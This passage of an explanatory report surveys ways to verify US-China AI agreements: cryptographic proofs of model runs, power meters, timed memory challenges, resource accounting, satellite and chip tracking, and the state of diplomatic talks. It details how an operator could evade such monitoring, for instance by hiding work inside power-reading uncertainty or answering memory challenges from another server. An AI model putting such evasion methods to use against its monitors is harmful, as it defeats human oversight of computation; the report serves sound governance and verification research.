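Proofs take a lot of computation partly because they use very large whole numbers, often about 256 bits long, whereas AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The prover also needs a lot of memory because it has to account for every intermediate result. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory to handle 1,024 tokens with its 270-million-weight model, and Xia and colleagues could not get it to work with a 7-billion-weight model. One fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory but ran on one with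 80.

Better hardware should help, but perhaps less than the headline speedups suggest. According to a survey that Cankaya cites, specialized hardware should make proving 10 to 100 times faster. Xia and colleagues found that most designs speed up only one part of the work. One design made sumcheck almost eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster, because another step then took most of the time. Only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed had been evaluated on a neural network. Their own four software changes to zkLLM cut the proving time for one layer from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

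#### The proof and the chip do different arithmetic

Today's proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips usually work with decimals and round them at every step. Sun and colleagues therefore converted their models to a whole-number format first. The conversion barely affected quality, raising a standard measure of prediction error for the 13-billion-weight model from 6.520 to 6.528. But the proof covers the converted model, which may not give exactly the same answer as the chip did.

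In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where the goal is to prove exactly what the chips did. Cankaya would like to close it for inference too, because any difference the verifier has to tolerate gives the prover room to hide information. Cankaya's program for imitating the rounding of Nvidia chips might one day run inside a proof, but nobody knows how much computation that would add.

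Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove training with the chips' actual rounding:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the initial weights and a private description of the model's design.
2. During training, the developer's chips hash intermediate results from every layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers, so the developer can't invent a consistent record of training that never took place.
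3. The verifier picks a step. The developer repeats it on ordinary chips and then proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct and match the hashes.

The slow cryptography covers only those parts, so the rest of the training can run on normal hardware. For a model with 405 billion weights, the estimated overhead during training is 2–10%, not counting the proofs. Baker and colleagues reported earlier estimates that proving a whole training run would have an overhead of about 500,000 times the original computation.

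The design has not yet been built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working demonstration to take about three years. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the reinforcement learning that usually follows the main training run, or training across several data centers. Many frontier models involve at least one of these.

#### Secrets and assumptions

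Most existing proofs hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, because the architecture determines the structure of the proof. AI companies often treat the architecture as a trade secret. Cankaya cites a method that reveals only a model's approximate size, but it was designed for a kind of network used mainly for images. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' blueprint would also keep the architecture private.

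A state with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge some proofs. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a system that proves inference one layer at a time, notes that its commitments would not withstand such a computer. Hash-based commitments probably would, but Xia and colleagues found no system that used them to prove a complete language model. In their test on one block of a model, hash-based commitments made the proof about seven times larger but cut the time to produce it by a third.

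#### What a valid proof shows

A valid proof can show that an approved model wrote an answer, but not that the answer served a permitted purpose. Rowstron argues that zero-knowledge proofs suit precise mathematical statements but are a poor fit for questions that require interpretation. Enforcing a rule against covert influence campaigns would therefore still require an inspector that could read the conversations, and a protected environment for it to read them in.

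A valid proof, like a matching replay, is weak evidence of how much computing the job required. Xia and colleagues warn that a prover could choose a large model's weights so that the model does no more than a much smaller one. The large model would still have the declared architecture and number of weights, and its proofs would be valid.

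## Measuring hidden computation inside the facility: power and memory

Replay tests only declared work, and taps on the outside links can miss a hidden job if its results stay in the building or are short enough to send out without exceeding a leakage cap. For example, the operator of Horinger could secretly train a model and keep it on site, or run a month-long computation whose answer fits on one line.

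A hidden job still uses electricity, memory and chip time. A verifier could therefore look for one by measuring the site's power use, testing what its memory holds, or calculating how much of its capacity the declared jobs use.

### What a power meter can rule out

AI chips report their own power use, but the prover controls the chips and could falsify the reports. The verifier could instead add a separate meter to the power cable in an existing data center and guard it against tampering. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham work out how much hidden computation such a meter could miss.

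They assume that the verifier can trust the meter and that the prover controls everything else, including the programs, the data and the speed of the chips. They also assume that the declared work really ran, because a prover that declared work it never did could have spent all of that work's energy on something else. A meter can't confirm that the work ran, so the verifier would have to establish it by replay or some other method. This is hard to do, because even a matching replay is weak evidence of how much computing a job took.

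A meter measures energy, not computation, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, the chip's voltage and other factors. Suppose a declared job could plausibly have used from 60 to 100 units of energy, and the meter shows 100. The job may have used all 100 units, or it may have used 60 while hidden work used the other 40.

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of hidden computation that a reading can't exclude. They express it as a share of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it could have done in the same period if it had spent all its time on the declared kind of work. Hidden work has to fit within two limits, and β is the smaller of them:

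- energy limit = (*h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + *e*) ÷ *c*
- time limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

| Term | Meaning | Value for the A100 worst case |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Declared work as a share of capacity | 0.42 |
| *r*₁, *r*₂ | The least and most energy that a declared operation could plausibly take | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) |
| *e* | Uncertainty about all other energy use, such as idle power, divided by the machine's capacity | 0.132 picojoules per operation |
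| *c* | The least energy that a hidden operation could take | 0.51 picojoules |
| *γ* | Top speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work | 2 |

The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, because a larger job leaves more uncertainty about how much energy it needed. The time limit falls, because a busier machine has less idle time. β is therefore largest at some load between idle and full, and it is zero when declared work fills the machine.

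#### Results on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy values by running the same multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format. They assume the verifier has confirmed the declared format. For 16-bit numbers, this narrows the range to a factor of two. When idle, the chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

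With the values in the table, the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) ÷ 0.51, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity.

β can exceed one because capacity is counted in operations of the declared kind, and the chip may be faster at other kinds. An A100's published top speed is twice as high for 8-bit whole numbers as for 16-bit numbers. If declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of the time, the remaining 58% is enough for 8-bit operations equal to 116% of capacity.

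This figure is calculated as if the cheater could exploit every uncertainty at once, which may be more than any real program could achieve. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran an adversarial test, comparing honest runs with runs that contained hidden work but drew about the same total energy. The hidden work went undetected every time, and in the largest case it equaled 41% of capacity. The worst case for this chip and meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times capacity.

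Extra information brings the upper figure down. Each row of this table also keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it under the same operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as a typical piece of a language model | 0.071 |
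| The chip was in use throughout, so its idle power can't have been that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

β drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the prover's clock speed, because a chip's voltage, and so its energy per operation, changes with its clock speed. No method for measuring clock speed independently is ready for use, and without one β stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware uses almost exactly the same energy per operation as the prover's. Four A100s matched to within 2–3%, but if the verifier had to use another vendor's chips, β might be about 0.54.

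The third row is an assumption about the cheater. Kimpson and colleagues measured two versions of one layer of a small language model, and these needed about five times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive work the chip could do. They don't claim that all useful work needs this much.

If the 0.059 figure held for a fleet of 200,000 chips, hidden work could still equal the full output of 11,800 of them. In Gloria Z's example, 100 GPUs were enough to reach a strict treaty threshold in about 100 days.

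Nobody has shown that the figure holds for a fleet. All the measurements come from single A100s, and the energy readings came from the chip's own counter, not an external meter. An external meter would also record losses in power conversion and cooling, which would add uncertainty. On the other hand, the analysis uses only total energy, and changes in power over time might reveal more.

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide, and that verifiers should combine them with other measurements. For example, an antenna beside the rack might pick up the chip's clock speed.

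#### Recognizing declared jobs

A meter might also help show what kind of work ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a method that compares the electrical current feeding a GPU with a reference set of declared jobs. The method worked when the reference set included every declared job, but failed when one was missing. In some cases it flagged honest work.

One of the study's scores fell between 0.66 and 0.71 for hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI, so it couldn't distinguish them. The paper suggests that an agreement could require operators to declare every job, so that an alarm about anything unfamiliar would work like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. The paper also cites tests in which a related method detected training hidden among declared inference, using simulated power readings from a data center.

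### Timed memory challenges

A model has to be in memory to run, and a training run has to store its weights between steps. Cankaya proposes checking what is in memory with memory challenges, which are timed questions about the data a machine should hold. The verifier could ask for a random piece of a file that the prover claims is in a server's memory. If the piece isn't there, the server has to fetch it from elsewhere or recompute it, and the delay may reveal that it was missing.

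| Where the data is | Typical time to retrieve it |
|---|---|
| The server's own working memory | 0.07–0.2 microseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1–2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3–6 microseconds |

Cankaya took these times from product specifications and earlier research. With carefully tuned software, a timing device right next to the server would have an error of tens to a few hundred nanoseconds (thousandths of a microsecond). The gap between local and remote memory would be about ten times that error. If the device were farther away, network delays could hide the gap. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) cites the same objection to remote timing checks in general, and adds that it is hard to estimate how long software should take to run.

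The same technique can show that a machine holds nothing else. The verifier has the prover fill all the memory and drives with random data, which can't be compressed, then challenges it to return the data at random positions. If the machine can return the right data from every position in time, it has no room for a hidden model or its saved versions. The sampling formula applies here too, so a few hundred random challenges would probably expose a prover that had kept back 1% of the memory.

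Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole pod's working memory this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping the drives in its servers would take hours. The pod can't do any other work in the meantime.

#### Amodo Design's first test

Amodo Design has tried out a wipe on a small computer and measured the speed of the main steps on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier could send the random data over the network, but filling a rack with 500 terabytes would take two to three hours over a typical fast link. Amodo instead had the machine generate the data:

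1. The verifier sends a short seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to compute a huge number of hashes, most of which depend on several earlier ones.
3. It fills its memory with those hashes that would take longest to compute again.
4. The verifier asks for the contents of random positions and sets a time limit for each answer.

The verifier needs to compute only the answers it plans to check. The time limit has to be short enough that the machine can't discard the data and recompute it on demand. Amodo Design assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the server's processors could compute about 40,900 hashes. It therefore arranged the data so that recomputing any one entry would take at least 65,536 hashes.

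This protection takes a lot of computation because the machine has to compute many hashes that it doesn't keep. In the simplest version, filling 130 gigabytes of memory would have required computing more than 2,000 times as many hashes as would fit in it, which would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections made this much faster. Based on the measured speeds, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one server tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting the drives. These figures replace earlier ones that left out part of the security requirement.

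Drives are much slower. One advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 when Amodo filled it completely, so writing one terabyte took over an hour and a half. At that rate, filling a 15-terabyte system would take about a day. Writing to several drives at once might help, and Amodo is also considering designs that keep storage separate from the servers.

The delay matters because the operator loses revenue while the chips are idle. Cankaya estimates this loss at $100,000 a day for a pod of 256 GPUs. At that rate, a 43-minute wipe would cost about $3,000.

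Some memory can't be wiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, the program wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of memory and the whole attached drive. Amodo Design thinks it can keep the unwiped part of a large system below one gigabyte, though that would still be enough to hold a small model. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

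#### Help from another machine

A wipe proves nothing if another machine can answer the challenges. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), researchers have studied software-based wipes since 2010, but until 2019 every method assumed that the machine was cut off from outside help. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) proved that their methods are secure under a weaker condition, that communication with any outside helper is relatively slow. Amodo used one of their methods.

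Inside a data center, though, a machine can reach another server's memory in one or two microseconds. Amodo's limit of one millisecond is at least 500 times as long, so although it can stop a machine from recomputing its data, the machine can still fetch the data from another server.

The prover therefore has to simultaneously wipe all the machines that can reach one another quickly, so that none of them has room to store anything for the others. The verifier also has to rule out help from machines outside the group, either by disconnecting them or by measuring response times more precisely. Wiping a large training cluster this way could mean stopping thousands of chips at once.

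### Checking machines by timing alone

Researchers have used timing to check computers without relying on secret keys or special security chips. Early systems such as SWATT and Pioneer made a device compute a checksum by reading its memory in an unpredictable order. If someone had altered the software and tried to hide the change, the device would take longer to produce the right answer.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) describes a recent version for a small ARM computer. It scans the chip's fast memory 500 times in random order, so a hidden program has to keep moving to slower memory outside the chip, and the delays add up. The prototype could detect a single added instruction, and it checked 192 kilobytes in about ten seconds. But the device that times the scan has to be close by, on a connection whose delay varies very little.

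In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on an H100, an AI chip. They placed 60 gigabytes of random data in its memory, about 300,000 times as much as Doku and Dinda checked. At unpredictable moments, the GPU had to compute a response that depended on the data. When the data was in the host server's memory instead, the response took over 350 milliseconds longer, which was easy to detect. Running a language model with 72 billion weights on the same GPU also caused a visible delay, because the model and the data didn't both fit in its memory.

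The checks used little power and barely slowed other work, but the random data took up most of the GPU's memory, which an honest operator would need for its own models. Monfared and colleagues also gave the GPU puzzles and timed its answers. Other work on the GPU delayed the answers, but the puzzles had to run continuously, which used more power and slowed the declared work.

The researchers don't present any of these measurements as proof of what a GPU is doing, and they have not yet calculated how often the checks would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Their method also allows another GPU of the same model to respond in place of the one under test. They accept this in the settings they consider, but it would be a serious gap in a data center with thousands of identical GPUs.

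#### What nobody has shown yet

The unsolved problem is telling one server's memory from another's over a network. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this at any point in a data center's network. Nobody has published a set of response times measured from the places where a verifier might put a timing device, such as a server's network port or a few switches away. Without these measurements, it is unclear whether a slightly modified network tap could be enough or whether every server would need its own device.

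Cankaya expects one device for each group of directly linked GPUs to cost far less than the GPUs. Engineers would still have to design a way to challenge ordinary data, such as weights and customers' conversations, while the servers kept working normally. For now, Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps.

### Adding up the declared work

Resource accounting compares the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs can produce 385,000 tokens a second at full capacity. If the pod's records show only 300,000, the declared work accounts for about 78% of that capacity. The other 22% may have been idle or used for hidden work.

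A real comparison would be more complicated, because long conversations, large models and training all use the hardware differently. Cankaya suggests simulating how much memory, data transfer and computing the declared jobs needed, then comparing the result with the tokens or training updates that the machines produced. Exact replay could make the simulation more accurate by confirming details such as the batch size, which affect how busy the chips were.

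Good accounting would also make power readings more useful, because β falls toward zero as the share of time spent on declared work approaches 100%. But this again assumes the declared jobs really required that much computing.

Very little of this work is public. Cankaya's June 2026 draft describes resource accounting in two short paragraphs and says that other researchers are working on it but have not yet published. In a related project, also unpublished at that time, the verifier would fill all of a machine's memory with its own data, then require the machine to return the data at random positions before a deadline. The draft gives no test results or error rates for either method, so there is no published estimate of how much unexplained capacity an honest data center would normally have.

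## Which rules could be checked, and which sites would be missed

How much unexplained capacity a verifier can accept depends on the rule it wants to enforce. Suppose nobody can account for 1% of the chip time at Horinger, the equivalent of about 810 chips. That might not matter under a generous cap on training. But if those chips were as fast as the ones in Cankaya's reference fleet, they could answer almost 70 million forbidden requests a day.

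The rule also determines what evidence the verifier needs:

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the computation used for training | No training run exceeded the limit | Chip counts, job records and re-runs of a sample | Several small sites could share one run |
| Ban on unreported training | Reported jobs account for all the chips' time | The same, plus commitments to each saved version of a model | A hidden job leaves no record to sample |
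| List of approved models | Every answer came from a model on the list | Hashed traffic and replay | Totals are no help, so every job needs a record |
| Ban on certain uses | What each conversation was for | Readable prompts and answers, examined confidentially | Someone has to judge the purpose |

### Totals or individual jobs

Cankaya argues that totals are too coarse to catch covert development or use. These totals include the computation used to train a model and the split of a site's computing between training and inference. A verifier could confirm both figures at Horinger without learning whether an approved model was used that week to help with homework or to write propaganda. Totals also reveal little about compliance with two other rules on Cankaya's illustrative list. One would require advanced models to reason in a form that people can monitor, and the other would require developers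 to give an independent body a commitment to every saved version of a model.

Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (one run of data through a model) and links it to a time and a machine. In principle, the verifier could check such records against any rule, including one the two sides adopt later. Cankaya asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart show how a verifier could enforce a cap on training with much less. They chose this example partly because the size of a training run is sometimes a rough guide to a model's risk, and partly because existing policies already use it. The verifier would:

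1. locate the AI chips and keep track of them
2. set aside sites that could not support a large training run
3. check the other sites' records of what their chips did, for instance by re-running some of the work
4. show that the remaining chip time is too short for a run above the cap.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, if they had the political will to give inspectors enough access. Interviews and whistleblower programs could help verify compliance with a wide range of rules. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, proposing that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI labs and data centers, question them and examine the hardware. A large training run would be very hard to hide from these inspectors.

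Simple inspection seems most useful against violations that need many chips and many people. It would be much less useful against an influence campaign run on an approved model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future rules may have to cover inference and the training that follows the main run. Even enforcing their cap might require inspectors to monitor fairly small data centers, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together.

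If monitoring leaves too much doubt, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a reliable last resort. It would work for a pause, but not for a rule that lets data centers keep serving customers.

Engineers building these tools also need to know which rules governments care about. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim.

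### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would combine technology with human sources. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, they propose six largely independent layers:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips run, for confidential analysis | The chips' suppliers may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
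| Power meters and similar sensors | Check that re-run samples and declared jobs add up to the site's total computing | The analysis methods are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's help | Third parties have difficulty checking the findings |

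Baker and colleagues intend a full version of each layer to verify compliance on its own, so that the others provide backup if one fails. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements because these are less robust.

None of the three technical layers is ready to be relied on alone. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around them until research advances substantially. The human layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state. The technical layers also share some weak points. For example, the taps and sensors would probably both need secure computers to analyze confidential records, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both layers.

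The third layer also needs all its parts to work, because a power meter alone puts only a weak limit on hidden work, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* showed.

### What could be verifiable within five years

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They conclude that states can't yet verify detailed rules about data-center computations, but could after those five years. For detecting and responding to AI emergencies, their answer changes from "no" today to "maybe" after five years. States could already verify an agreement to pool their resources for a shared project, because such projects normally give every member enough information to see how the others use those resources.

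Harack and colleagues reach these conclusions despite four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. The five-year figure is still a forecast, and the designs it depends on have been tested only on a small scale.

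They are much less hopeful about weapons and other mobile devices with sensitive uses. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years. Taps, guards and metal enclosures suit a building, but a drone moves and may carry its own AI model. Its owner also has strong military reasons not to let a rival examine it.

### Sites the verifier does not know about

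All the monitoring equipment described so far has to be installed at a known site. Even a perfect system at Horinger would not detect a second data center that China had not declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compare three tasks: monitoring known chips, keeping track of new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

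Public information shows who owns most frontier AI chips, but not where most of them are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it identified housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

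Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. It told 404 Media that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

#### What satellites can find

Satellites can find large data centers mainly because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a relatively small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

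In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The threshold of 10,000 H100s for reliable detection comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The threshold also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centers with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

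A major advantage of satellites is that they don't need the other state's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access they require. Electricity records, for example, require the cooperation of power companies, and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from an underground site, but inspectors would first need to know where to put them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several.

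#### The case of underwater data centers

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one possible kind of hidden site in detail: a seabed data center running a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Fixing many of the faults in such clusters requires someone to reconnect a cable or clean an optical part.

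Once a seabed data center was running, satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in calm, shallow water. Underwater microphones would work slightly better, but analysts might not be able to tell what was making the noise. Construction would be easier to notice, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised building on land, but they don't rule out the seabed.

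#### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines needed to produce them, so new chips are easier to track than secret construction is to detect. If the tracking worked, inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

But the United States and China would each have to believe the other's production figures. At Horinger, for example, American officials would need reliable figures for Huawei's own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how the two countries would check each other's domestic controls.

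### How much hidden computation would matter

No search will find every chip, so the two sides have to decide how many missed chips they can tolerate. Cankaya lists this among the open questions. The answer depends on whether a state would need several secret training runs to defeat a slowdown, how large those runs would have to be, and how much hidden inference or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would be dangerous.

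Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals. Four set a strict cap on training, and the highest caps are a thousand times the lowest. The chip counts below are based on 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, as in Gloria Z's example. Real training is usually less efficient, so it would need more chips or more time.

| Strict cap, in operations | Proposals with this cap | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | How hard a single site of that size is to find |
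|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | About 116 | No distinctive outward signs |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | About 1,160 | Easy to mistake for an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | About 116,000 | Hard to hide, but not impossible |

The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Today's satellite methods could help enforce the highest cap but would be almost useless for the lowest.

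The same uncertainty affects monitoring inside known sites. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that, under its most favorable assumptions, power monitoring could miss hidden work equal to 5.9% of capacity. For 200,000 chips, that would be about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which is 100 times the lowest cap but a tenth of the highest. Power monitoring could therefore be adequate for a treaty with the highest cap but far too weak for one with the lowest.

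The dangerous amount of computing will also change. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a cap would have to fall over time to give the same protection. The draft treaty would also restrict research to try to slow these improvements. Research is harder to control than chips are to count, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions.

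In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, which concerns a proposed US-China deal, a reader cited a median estimate that a secret project might have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. The reader worried that this would be enough to build superintelligence. A defender of the plan replied that it would limit new algorithms while letting declared computing grow, because algorithms spread to secret projects but computing power doesn't. The danger would then depend partly on how much computing the honest projects had.

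In Gan's model, the dangerous amount also depends on what the honest side is doing. A country that is behind learns partly from the leader and has less left to learn as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than one would expect from its initial lead. In Gan's illustrative example, verified safety research by both sides would extend the life of an agreement from about 19 months to 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8.

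Engineers can't know whether their equipment is good enough until the parties settle on a figure for how much cheating the agreement can survive. How many records to check, how much a building may leak and how much error a power reading may have all depend on that figure.

### Where the US-China talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had not published any terms for verifying an AI agreement. Their talks had dealt with communication and broad principles.

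China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Washington initially issued no matching statement. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent described this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Lim and Kok (2026) name mistrust as one of the obstacles in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

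Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could help in an emergency, but it would not let either country check the other's data centers.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work by November 28, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, because even a complete record of a data center's traffic might not show whether an officer had considered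 a recommendation or simply approved it.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On November 24, a joint US-Chinese team published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn general goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The team writes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with governments and industry.

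Some Chinese experts have also argued for technical verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and favors cryptographic proofs.

American experts disagree about whether the official dialogue should cover verification yet. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices, limited to shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and warn against treating it like an arms control negotiation. IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to start preparing verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

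### Sovereignty, secrecy and false assurance

Verification would require each state to admit a rival's equipment, and probably its inspectors, to some of its most valuable sites. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes Plan A for seeking declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI computing. Friedman also denies that such a system could be "trustless". Each state would still have to trust the initial chip counts, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying.

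The designs for untrusted data centers try to reduce these risks. Lawfare also suggests privacy-preserving computation as a possible answer to the secrecy problem. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. These protections would make inspections less intrusive but would not remove the need for shared institutions. AI Frontiers points out that banks and nuclear power plants already accept inspectors. However, a bank's inspectors usually come from its own government, which makes them much easier to accept than a rival government's.

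Military work is harder to include. A treaty that exempted military data centers would let a state move forbidden work there, but one that included them would require each state to expose its defenses to a likely opponent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues call this tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from other sensitive sites where possible, so that inspecting one doesn't expose the other. This would help protect the other sites, but the computations themselves might still be secret.

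A working system could also create false confidence. After years of clean reports from known sites, a government might believe that its rival was complying while the violation took place somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if nobody can find hidden sites, inspectors will see only the computing that states choose to show them. Friedman adds that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement once its leaders or its relative power have changed.

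Supporters of verification point out that arms control never depended on perfect monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems in verifying AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. It recommends developing secure and affordable ways to inspect AI hardware, and setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Such a system would be safe only if governments kept in mind how much it could miss.
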